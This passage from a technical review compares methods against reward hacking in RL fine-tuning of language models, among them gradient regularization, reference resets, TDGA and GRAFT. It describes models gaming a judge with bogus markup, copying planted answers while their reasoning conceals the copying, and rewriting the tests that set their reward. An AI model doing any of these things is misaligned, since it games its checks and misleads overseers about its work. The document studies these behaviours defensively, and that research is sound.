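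Depth can make small updates more harmful. Koubbi and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small change to the value matrix leaves the model's internal representations nearly the same up to a certain depth. Under further conditions, the representations diverge from the originals beyond that depth. During LoRA training of Qwen3-0.6B, the first layer whose representations differed from the original model's by more than 20 percent moved from around layer 28 early in training to around layer 16 by the end. A cap on update size that protects a shallow network may therefore be too loose for a deeper one.

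## Steering towards flat regions: gradient regularization and reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues steer training towards flat regions, where a small change in the weights barely changes the proxy reward, because they expect the proxy to be more accurate there. They don't limit the size, rank or form of the weight update. Their best evidence comes from summarization, where periodically resetting the reference model raised the true reward at the same KL divergence. Their theory covers only one kind of exploit, in which very similar answers get very different scores.

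### From a small gradient to an accurate reward

Ideally, training would maximize the proxy reward minus a penalty for the proxy's own errors on the model's current answers. Measuring those errors would take fresh human comparisons throughout training, so Ackermann and colleagues penalize the length of the gradient instead:

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\phi$ the model's weights and $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty, which is called gradient regularization. Three steps connect this penalty to the accuracy of the proxy.

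Penalizing the squared length of the gradient favors flat maxima. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but noise keeps training near the top instead of exactly on it. If the reward at distance $x$ from the top is $cx^2/2$ lower, the gradient there has length $c|x|$. At a distance of 0.1, that is 0.1 for a broad peak with $c = 1$ and 10 for a sharp one with $c = 100$, so the penalty is 10,000 times larger near the sharp peak.

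The second step goes from weights to answers, treating each answer as a point in a continuous space and the model as a Gaussian distribution whose mean moves when the weights change. If no small change in the weights lowers the average reward much, small shifts in the answers shouldn't either. If the proxy is also smooth, it must be fairly flat near the mean. Two nearby answers can then have very different scores only if at least one is far from the mean, and such answers are rare.

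The proof of this step has a gap. Suppose the weights can change by 0.1 in any direction without much loss of reward, and the matrix $W_0 = \text{diag}(3,1)$ converts changes in the weights into shifts of the mean answer. The mean can shift by 0.3 along one axis but only by 0.1 along the other. The proposition gives 0.3 as an upper limit on the radius within which answers are safe, but safety in every direction is guaranteed only within a radius of 0.1. If the second singular value were close to zero, flatness in the weights would guarantee almost nothing about answers along that axis.

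In the third step, sharp differences between similar answers imply errors. If the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\text{proxy}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\text{true}) \ge 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P$$

The left side is the proxy's excess Bradley–Terry loss, or how much worse it predicts preferences than the true reward would. $P$ is the share of answer pairs that lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but have proxy scores more than $K$ apart, with $K > L\delta$. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most 0.5, while their proxy scores differ by 2. Raters would prefer the better answer at most 62 percent of the time, but the proxy predicts 88 percent for the answer it scores higher. If a tenth of all pairs were like this, the excess loss would be at least 0.013.

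The inequality works in only one direction. Sharp differences imply errors, but a proxy without sharp differences can still be wrong.

Language models also violate the assumptions. Text is discrete, a model's answers don't follow a Gaussian distribution, and there is no standard distance between two answers. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, using the model's internal representations. But in mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so the true reward isn't smooth under most natural distances.

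Flatness also depends on which weights a network uses to compute a given function. If two consecutive weights are both 1, changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves their product the same but makes the squared gradient 50 times larger. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) lists sensitivity to such rescaling as a known drawback of a closely related method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). The paper uses SAM for a different purpose, to keep a model's correct answers diverse during reinforcement learning.

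### Two gradients per step

The exact gradient of the penalty requires second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. The algorithm estimates them from two ordinary gradients:

1. The model writes answers, the proxy scores them, and the algorithm computes the gradient $g_1$ of the training loss.
2. It temporarily moves the weights by $\varepsilon g_1$, a small step that makes the loss worse.
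3. It computes the gradient $g_2$ at the new point, using the same answers and scores.
4. It restores the weights and updates them with the combined gradient

$$g = g_1 + \gamma\,\frac{g_2 - g_1}{\varepsilon}$$

On a surface with a constant slope, $g_1$ equals $g_2$, so the update is the ordinary one. The math experiments used 0.001 for both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, so the combined gradient was $g_2$. This is almost the same as SAM, which also uses the gradient at a perturbed point but fixes the size of the perturbation. Computing the second gradient raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

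A toy example shows how the penalty could affect an exploit. Suppose a single weight $x$ controls how often the model uses the exploit, with probability $p = \sigma(cx)$, and the exploit earns one extra point. The penalty multiplies the ordinary step by

$$1 - \gamma c^2\, p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

The table gives this factor for $\gamma = 0.001$, when the model uses the exploit 10 percent of the time.

| Steepness $c$ | Step compared with ordinary training |
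|---|---|
| 10 | 99 percent |
| 100 | 28 percent |
| 150 | −62 percent (away from the exploit) |

The gentle exploit spreads almost as fast as before, and the steeper one spreads more slowly. At $c = 150$, the penalty creates a barrier, and the exploit's probability settles at about 5 percent. If noise pushed the probability past about 41 percent, where the barrier ends, the model would still adopt the exploit. The same penalty can therefore prevent an exploit, delay it or have almost no effect, depending on how sharply the reward rises.

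### Why resets should make no difference

Reference resets are an indirect way to reach flat regions. Training uses an ordinary KL penalty, but every 200 steps the current model becomes the new reference. Ackermann and colleagues took the idea from ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs on reasoning tasks. ProRL used resets to keep the KL penalty from outweighing the reward.

If each stage reached its exact optimum, resets would only weaken the penalty. Each stage would multiply the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to rescaling, so $k$ stages would multiply the original ones by $e^{kr/\beta}$, which is the solution for a single stage with coefficient $\beta/k$. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) derives the same result. Resets would then have the same effect as lowering the coefficient with a fixed reference,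 so any further advantage must come from how real training falls short of the optimum.

The proposed explanation is that noise in gradient descent moves a model towards flatter regions once its reward has leveled off, and each reset lets the next stage start from there. In a run with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient norm jumped after each reset and fell once the reward had stabilized. The reward model's loss on current answers also fell, as did the largest drop in reward among 32 random changes to the weights. All three fell late in each stage, so they are correlated, but the run doesn't establish which one caused the others.

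### Resets in summarization

In their main test, Ackermann and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' gold-model setup to summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained language models with DPO and a variant of GRPO, and used the gold model to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO with a fixed KL penalty | GRPO with resets |
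|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets raised the win rate of three of the four GRPO models by 8 to 16 points but didn't help Qwen 1.5B, which already did well with a fixed penalty. The table doesn't show how much results vary between repeated runs, though a 16-point difference is unlikely to be evaluation noise.

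For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues also plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the original model. The run with resets did better than the runs at every fixed KL weight they tried. Slower training alone couldn't raise the gold reward at equal divergence, so resets improved the tradeoff between reward and divergence, at least for this model.

A second comparison, which doesn't rely on KL divergence, set a run with resets and $\beta = 0.3$ against a run with a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.06$. The formula treats these settings as equivalent after five stages. At step 1,200, after six stages, the two runs had roughly similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward.

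Part of the benefit seems to come from weakening the penalty over time. When the researchers kept the original reference but divided $\beta$ by the stage number, the results were notably better than with a constant $\beta$, though not as good as with full resets. Longer stages also gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence, but took more compute. This fits the idea that training needs time to settle into a flat region, but longer stages could also help for other reasons.

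Resets can also help when the reward is reliable. Zhang and Zhang used their own algorithm to train models on math problems with automatically checked answers. The average score on five benchmarks was 33.0 with a fixed reference and 46.6 with regular resets. The fixed reference probably held back useful learning in this case, so better results after resets don't by themselves show that a model is exploiting the reward less.

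### Trust-region DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, had already applied resets to DPO, under the name trust-region DPO. Their hard update copies the current model into the reference at fixed intervals, such as every 512 steps. Their soft update mixes the two at every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

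With $\alpha = 0.6$, the reference trails the model by only a step or two.

Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation is almost the opposite of the one based on flatness. As DPO widens the gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers, its loss becomes flatter and the gradient shrinks. A pair with a gap of zero has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, while a pair with a gap of 4 has a weight of 0.018. If training has begun to make both answers less likely, the small gradient makes this hard to reverse. A reset returns every gap to zero and restores the curvature of the loss. The two explanations don't strictly contradict each other, because Gorbatovski and colleagues consider the DPO loss, while Ackermann and colleagues consider the surface of a learned reward.

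Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on dialogues and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts. At low KL divergence, DPO did about equally well with and without resets. At higher divergence, ordinary DPO declined earlier, while the version with resets reached a higher peak. IPO and KTO, another related method, showed the same pattern. Like the GRPO result, this suggests that the frontier moved.

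This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that resets changed DPO's win rates by less than two points, because that finding was about summarization, where Gorbatovski and colleagues' own results were mixed. Across three model sizes and two kinds of update, the win rate against ordinary DPO minus the loss rate ranged from −8 to +8 points, with a sampling error of about 4. Their gains were larger on general instructions. For Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.2 percent with ordinary DPO and 27.7 percent with hard updates, but the score for ordinary DPO came from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

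Ackermann and colleagues speculate that resets help GRPO more than DPO because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. Another difference is that GRPO trains on answers the model has just written, while DPO trains on the same recorded pairs after every reset.

### Explicit regularization against a reward model

In the next experiments, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty entirely with gradient regularization. They trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions from AlpacaFarm. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preference labels and judged the final answers. The table gives win rates (%) against reference answers.

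| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets with KL penalty | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The researchers stopped each run early, based on its win rate on training prompts. This helps distinguish better performance from delayed over-optimization, because each method could stop near its own peak, and slower training alone doesn't raise that peak. They repeated the process for the 1.5B model with three different starting models and reward models. Each time, gradient regularization reached its stopping point sooner than the KL penalty, and its win rate was 1.6 to 3.2 points higher. With the most accurate of the three reward models, reference resets did better still, with a win rate of 42.4 percent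 compared with 40.2 for gradient regularization.

These results don't establish that gradient regularization is better in general. In small tests on the summarization task with Pythia 1B, its best win rate was 58.4 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for a tuned KL penalty and 78.1 percent for resets. Those tests used one run per setting and may have differed in length. The win rate was also sensitive to the strength of the gradient regularization, falling to 48.7 percent at $\gamma = 0.0003$ and 47.6 percent at $\gamma = 0.01$.

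### Fooling a judge on math problems

The most striking result comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, was given the correct answer and scored each response for correctness from 1 to 5. Rules added points for formatting. For comparison, other runs replaced the judge with a rule that checked the final answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved after training.

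| Regularization | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularization, the 0.5B model learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented markup tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The gradient norm started to rise at about the same time, so it could be a useful warning sign.

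The comparison with the KL penalty is less conclusive here than in summarization. The table shows accuracy only after training, and an earlier checkpoint of the unregularized model might have done much better than 1.9 percent. The researchers tried only one KL weight, didn't tune it for this task, trained the 1.5B models only once per method, and didn't plot accuracy against KL divergence. Gradient regularization prevented a collapse during these runs, but the results don't establish whether it moved the frontier or only delayed the collapse. Deng and colleagues later found a loophole that gradient regularization only delayed.

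The runs without a judge had a milder problem. Formatting could earn up to 3 points and a correct answer only 2, so the proxy reward strongly encouraged the model to perfect the format first. With gradient regularization, the 0.5B model followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems.

### Flat but wrong

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization may favor maxima that are flat but incorrect. It could then cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They didn't observe this and don't know of any proxy reward with such maxima.

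Padding may be an example. If a reward model adds 0.1 points for every extra sentence, ten extra sentences earn a full point. But two answers that differ by one sentence get nearly the same score, so under the theory, there is no sharp difference between them. In the toy example, padding would be an exploit with a small $c$, which the penalty hardly slows. The AlpacaFarm and summarization experiments limited answers to 106 tokens, or about 80 words, which left little room for padding.

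Some direct evidence suggests that the penalty improves the proxy's accuracy. When the researchers trained Qwen 0.5B on summarization with strong gradient regularization, the reward model's loss on current answers fell below its starting value, which didn't happen with a KL penalty or resets. But the loss also depends on how hard the current answers are to tell apart, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean the reward model made fewer avoidable mistakes.

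### Perturbing the reward model instead

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply a similar idea to the reward model's weights. As in GRPO, an answer's advantage is its score relative to the average of its group. If the advantage has the wrong sign, training reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one. Their method, SignCert-PO, reduces the influence of answers whose advantage would change sign if the reward model's weights changed slightly.

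To keep the calculation cheap, it considers changes only in the reward model's last layer, which multiplies a list of features $h$ by weights $w$. The advantage of answer $j$ is $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average. The smallest change in $w$ that can flip its sign has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

The method then multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose one answer has an advantage of 2 and its features differ from the average by 10, while another has an advantage of 1 and its features differ by 2. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.2 and 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the advantages become −1.0 and 0.4, so training discourages the first answer even though it scored higher. The method sets $\epsilon$ so that the multiplier is negative for a chosen share of each batch, between 10 and 50 percent in the experiments.

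On the summarization task with Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO had a win rate of 60.0 percent after 2,000 steps, while ordinary training had 21.0 percent. Most of this difference arose because the ordinary run collapsed from a peak of 55.8 percent. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 percent, about 6 points higher, which is more than the variation between the three repeated runs. The reward model also stayed more accurate at each level of KL divergence. Both findings suggest that SignCert-PO improves the frontier as well as delaying collapse.

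The benefit varied between models. SignCert-PO didn't improve Qwen 1.5B's win rate on summarization, which was 66.0 percent with it and 66.9 without, but raised it from 26.9 to 48.6 percent on AlpacaFarm. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by the gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, which developers without access to the true reward couldn't do. They didn't test resets or gradient regularization alongside SignCert-PO. The 21.0 percent for ordinary training comes from a run that had already collapsed, so it isn't comparable with the 62.2 percent in the reset experiments.

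SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty either. With a very small KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed whether or not SignCert-PO was used. The method also has a weakness similar to that of gradient regularization. If a reward model has firmly learned to reward padding, a small change in its weights won't flip the sign, so the method will treat the mistaken preference as reliable.

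## Confining updates to directions learned from clean data

Trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA) restricts the directions in which training can change a layer's outputs, but not how far the outputs can move in those directions. Deng and colleagues tested it on math problems that revealed their answers. After about 190 steps, models trained with TDGA still solved about half of the problems honestly, while the true reward of models trained the ordinary way had fallen to zero. The results don't show whether TDGA stops models from exploiting the revealed answers or only slows training, and the restriction alone doesn't rule out the exploit.

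### Problems that give away their answers

The loophole comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to detect hidden reward hacking. Each math problem in the study begins with its correct answer, written to look like a problem number. A problem with the answer 48, for example, might begin with "48." The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model earns as much by copying the number as by solving the problem.

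A Qwen2.5-3B model learned to copy the number in the prompt, and failed when the researchers removed it or replaced it with a wrong one. The model's written reasoning often hid the copying. In one example, it calculated that a chess knight could earn 2 carrots, then switched to 0, the number from the prompt, with a vague justification.

Deng and colleagues used a model of the same size and the same data split, with 24,379 problems for training and 1,498 for evaluation. The proxy reward is the score on problems with the loophole, and the true reward is the score without it.

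### Two runs and a change of direction

TDGA builds on a finding about reinforcement learning without a loophole. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the leading singular direction of each matrix's update, and the trained models retained on average 99 percent of their accuracy. The abstract instead describes this as over 99 percent of the gains, which is a different measure. If training raised accuracy from 50 to 80 percent, keeping 99 percent of the final accuracy would mean keeping about 97 percent of the gain. The leading direction also followed a nearly straight path during training.

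Deng and colleagues tested whether hacking disturbs that path by measuring the cosine of the angle between the total update's leading output direction at step 20 and at step 80. In a clean run, the cosine averaged around 0.8 (about 37 degrees) for nearly every type of weight matrix. In a run that learned the exploit, it was roughly 0.2 lower (about 53 degrees), and in the worst layers it sometimes fell below 0.1, close to a right angle. Comparing the five leading directions instead of one gave a similar gap.

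The gap appears in many matrices, but they all come from one pair of runs, so it's unclear how much the cosine would vary between two clean runs. Ordinary training had also nearly maximized the proxy reward by step 50, so the steps compared span the switch from solving problems to copying answers. A switch from one useful skill to another might change the update's direction just as much.

The cosine also depends on how far the model moved after step 20. If the update at step 20 has length 1 and later training adds a change at right angles to it, the cosine is 0.8 when that change has length 0.75 and 0.6 when it has length 1.33. A clean run with a higher learning rate could therefore look like a hacking run.

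Some evidence suggests that direction adds information. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that KL loss rose similarly in hacking and clean models, so output drift alone didn't reveal the exploit. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They computed a gradient for each answer and scaled it to length one, so only its direction remained. They sorted these gradients into two clusters, and a language model inspected 16 answers from each to decide which cluster contained the hacking.

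On math problems with the same kind of planted answer, the method detected copying at the earliest checkpoints, before copying became dominant around step 20. On coding and logic problems, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was around 80 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the best alternative. The comparisons use answers from the same checkpoint, so differences between training runs can't explain the results. But two kinds of gradient can share many directions even when they are easy to tell apart.

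### How the projection works

TDGA takes its trusted directions from the update that a short supervised phase on clean data makes to each weight matrix. If $u_1, \dots, u_K$ are the top $K$ output directions of that update and $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K$ their singular values, TDGA replaces each gradient $G$ during reinforcement learning with

$$G^{\parallel} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\, u_i u_i^\top G, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_K}$$

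Each row of $G$ belongs to one output of the layer. Take a layer with three outputs, and suppose clean training gave $u_1 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ with singular value 3 and $u_2 = (-0.6, 0.8, 0)$ with singular value 1. The weights $\alpha_i$ are then 0.75 and 0.25 at rank 2. For one input, let the gradient be $(1, 0, 2)$:

| Rule | Gradient after the rule | Length |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | (1, 0, 2) | 2.24 |
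| TDGA, rank 1 | (0.64, 0.48, 0) | 0.80 |
| TDGA, rank 2 | (0.57, 0.24, 0) | 0.62 |
| Ordinary projection, rank 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 |

Clean training never changed the third output, so all three projections remove that part of the gradient. TDGA also shrinks what remains, because its weights add up to one. If ten directions had equal singular values, each weight would be one tenth, and TDGA would shrink a gradient already within those directions to a tenth of its size. With plain gradient descent, TDGA therefore takes smaller steps as well as restricting their direction.

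Adam would undo a uniform shrinkage, but its tendency to step outside the allowed directions could be a serious problem. At rank 1, if the entries of $u_1$ followed a normal distribution, Adam's first step would be about 37 degrees away from $u_1$. The paper doesn't name the optimizer or mention projecting its steps, so it isn't clear how strictly the experiment enforced the restriction.

The source of the directions is another weak point. Cai and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning had neither of the properties that motivate TDGA. Its gains depended on many directions, and they didn't follow a straight path. The leading directions of a short supervised phase may therefore differ from those clean reinforcement learning would use. Deng and colleagues don't report how similar the two are.

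### True reward with and without the restriction

Deng and colleagues compared TDGA with ordinary reinforcement learning, gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). The last column of the table shows when the proxy reward leveled off near 0.9, which indicated that a model had adopted the exploit.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes | Proxy reward near 0.9 |
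|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 | by about step 50 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 | after a limited delay |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 | after a limited delay |
| TDGA, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 | not within 400 steps |
| TDGA, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 | not before step 200 |
| TDGA, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 | not before step 200 |

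The difference after two passes is far too large to be evaluation noise. The peaks are much closer together, with only 3.6 points between the highest and the lowest, and an accuracy near 50 percent on 1,498 problems has a standard error of 1.3 points. Picking the best of many noisy scores also favors runs that stay near their maximum for longer. SAM's peak was slightly above that of rank-1 TDGA, so stopping SAM at the right time would have given an equally good model, but with TDGA the developer wouldn't need to know when to stop.

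The scores of zero may exaggerate the loss of ability. If the evaluation removed the planted answers, a score of zero means the models could no longer solve even easy problems. If it replaced them with wrong answers, a model that always copied the given answer would score zero even if it could still do the math. The paper says only that the evaluation had no loophole.

Gradient regularization prevented a collapse in Ackermann and colleagues' math experiments, but here it only postponed one, possibly because the reward is flat around this exploit. Once a model reliably copies the number, nearly every answer earns the full reward, and small changes in the weights make little difference. This would be the kind of flat but incorrect maximum that Ackermann and colleagues warned about. Nobody measured the flatness, though, and the paper doesn't report how strong the regularization was or whether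 anyone tuned it for this task.

### The table ends at about step 190

The stated batch sizes show how long two passes took. Eight GPUs each processed 4 answers at a time and accumulated 64 such batches before updating the weights, which makes 2,048 answers per step. With 8 answers to each problem, a step covered 256 problems:

$$\frac{24{,}379}{256} \approx 95 \text{ steps per pass}, \qquad 2 \times 95 = 190 \text{ steps}$$

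This assumes that the batch size counts answers. If it counted problems, two passes would take only 24 steps, and ordinary training would have lost all its true reward well before its proxy reward leveled off at step 50, which seems unlikely.

Deng and colleagues write that ranks 5 and 10 "remain unhacked till 200 steps". The table seems to end about ten steps short of that. The wording could mean that hacking began at step 200 or that those runs stopped there. In either case, the scores after two passes can't show that ranks 5 and 10 prevent the exploit. Rank 10's true reward had fallen from 0.532 to 0.510 by then, which could be noise or the start of a decline.

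With rank 1, the defense lasted for at least 400 steps, or a little over four passes. This is stronger evidence, but it doesn't distinguish prevention from delay. If the projection made the model learn the exploit ten times more slowly, the proxy reward would have leveled off around step 500. The paper itself uses the word "delays" and describes the study as preliminary. A harder exploit can produce a similar delay without any restriction on the weights. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced the planted answer with a calculation, such as 3x3+3 for 12, models took longer to exploit it, but the reward still ended close to 1.

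The table omits the score before training, so it is also uncertain whether TDGA slows exploits more than useful learning. If the true reward was already about 0.5 at the start, the flat scores at rank 1 might mean that the model had barely changed. The paper also doesn't report whether reinforcement learning started from the original model or from the model produced by the supervised phase. If it was the latter, TDGA had a head start over the other methods.

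A useful control would project gradients onto the same number of random directions. Ten random directions out of 2,048 would keep about 7 percent of a typical gradient's length, so under plain gradient descent even directions unrelated to the task could delay hacking by making updates smaller. The experiment included neither this control nor a run with a lower learning rate.

### Clean directions may have room for the exploit

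TDGA can only exclude an exploit that needs output directions outside the trusted set. Copying may not need any. Suppose a layer's first output controls which number the model writes as its final answer. The first input carries the result of the model's calculation, and the second carries the number at the start of the prompt. Clean training and the exploit might then produce these updates:

$$\Delta W_{\text{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{exploit}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

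Both change only the first output, so a rank-1 projection based on the clean update leaves the exploit unchanged. TDGA deliberately leaves the input directions free. Restricting them too would block the exploit in this example, but it would also stop the model from learning to use any new input.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested a similar assumption about safety training. They took the leading singular directions of the weight changes made by alignment or safety training in five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the trained models on either math problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay in those directions. This preserved more of the improvement in math than keeping the part in random directions did, but it also preserved more of the harmful behavior.

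They also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80 percent math and 20 percent harmful examples, and removed the leading directions from the update. Math ability fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. They conclude that training along such directions has large effects, whether good or bad. The results show that directions learned from good behavior can also be effective for bad behavior. They don't prove that TDGA fails, because they projected finished updates from supervised training. One could test for the same problem in TDGA by projecting the update from a hacking run onto the clean directions and checking whether the model still copies.

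The method also needs clean data for a known task. In the math experiment, ordinary problems without planted answers were enough. To prevent padding, developers would need examples that don't themselves reward length, and if they had many of those, they could train a better reward model instead. TDGA's potential advantage is that a short supervised phase may need only a few examples. However, later training can't easily teach the model skills that need other output directions, which would be a greater problem for a general assistant than for a model that only solves math problems.

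### Projections that protect safety training

Researchers had already used projections to keep fine-tuning from undoing a model's safety training. *Safe LoRA* (2024) subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one and projects a finished low-rank update onto the result. *AsFT* (2025) penalizes changes at right angles to the alignment direction during training. *CSULoRA* (2026) keeps the part of a finished update that lies inside the estimated safe directions and shrinks the rest, rather than removing it as a hard projection would.

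Other methods remove only what conflicts with a trusted gradient. In Yi, Li and colleagues' *SafeGrad* (2025), that gradient comes from 100 safety examples, and the method recomputes it from a new batch at every step. If the task gradient $g$ and the safety gradient $s$ have a negative dot product, it replaces $g$ with

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s$$

and then adds the safety gradient itself. When a quarter of the fine-tuning data was harmful, ordinary fine-tuning produced unsafe responses to 53.8 percent of test prompts, compared with 4.2 percent for SafeGrad, at almost the same task accuracy. The projection may not deserve most of the credit. The average cosine between the two gradients was only −0.05 at that level of harmful data, so a typical projection would remove about 5 percent of the task gradient's length. SafeGrad also trains the model to match the original model's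 output probabilities on the safety examples, which could matter more.

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reverse the roles and protect general abilities from safety training. They compute gradients on small sets of general tasks and remove the span of those gradients from each safety gradient. The idea comes from older methods for learning tasks in sequence without forgetting. With supervised training followed by DPO, the average gain across safety and general benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 42.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7 to 33.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

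This protection holds only to first order, meaning for very small steps. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how a path that starts at right angles to a sensitive direction can bend into it. Suppose the task reward is $x + cxy$, safety depends on $y$, and training starts at $x = y = 0$. The first gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the first step doesn't change $y$. But as $x$ grows in proportion to time $t$, the slope along $y$ becomes $ct$, so $y$ grows roughly as $ct^2/2$. If the safety loss is proportional to $y^2$, it grows as $t^4$, and doubling the length of the run multiplies it by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a similar law for early training, assuming the original model is already optimal for the safety skills in question.

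Projecting every step would keep $y$ at zero in this example. However, the sensitive directions may change as the weights move, so Sun and colleagues recompute theirs periodically. Deng and colleagues report positive results from updating the trusted directions during training, but give no figures. The new directions would have to come from clean data, since directions taken from the reward run could include the exploit.

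Removing gradient conflicts may also not be enough. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning data can break safety training even when gradients don't strongly conflict.

### Changing the reward or isolating the exploit

No later paper appears to have repeated the TDGA experiment. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the TDGA paper, uses drift for a different purpose. Its method trains a model briefly on each of several rewards and relies on the one that changes the model's behavior least. The other rewards count only when an answer also satisfies that one. The method changes the reward and doesn't restrict the weights. With rewards for correctness and brevity, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1 percent of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0 percent when the two rewards were simply added. Giving brevity a smaller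 weight in the sum delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, a method that restricts weight updates without needing to know the safe directions in advance. GRAFT adds two sets of new neurons to a frozen model. A monitor flags answers it recognizes as hacks, which update only one of the sets, while all other answers update both. After training, the developers delete the set that received the flagged updates.

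They tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B, using arithmetic puzzles in which the model could rewrite the test that determined its reward. The monitor detected only the crudest hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. Penalizing flagged answers eliminated that hack, but the model learned instead to remove a constraint from the test, which it did in about 26 percent of its answers. With GRAFT, up to 38 percent of answers contained the crude hack before the deletion. Afterwards, the overall hack rate was close to zero. On a version of the puzzles without loopholes, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model. These results are averages over eight runs.

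Slow training can't explain this result, because the complete model had learned the exploit before the researchers deleted the extra neurons. The TDGA experiment has no comparable check. But GRAFT needs a monitor that catches at least some of the hacking, and in this experiment the researchers also trained the remaining neurons on separate coding problems that offered no opportunity to hack. When they trained the model without the monitor and then deleted the same neurons, it still hacked in about 22 percent of its answers.

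## When a restriction prevents an exploit and when it only delays it

A restriction prevents an exploit only if it rules the exploit out while still allowing the improvements developers want. Making every weight update smaller only slows down both the exploit and the improvements.

### An example with three answers

Suppose that, for some prompt, a model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.90, a good one with probability 0.09 and an exploit with probability 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The proxy correctly ranks the good answer above the ordinary one, but it ranks the exploit highest. The starting model's average true reward is 0.08.

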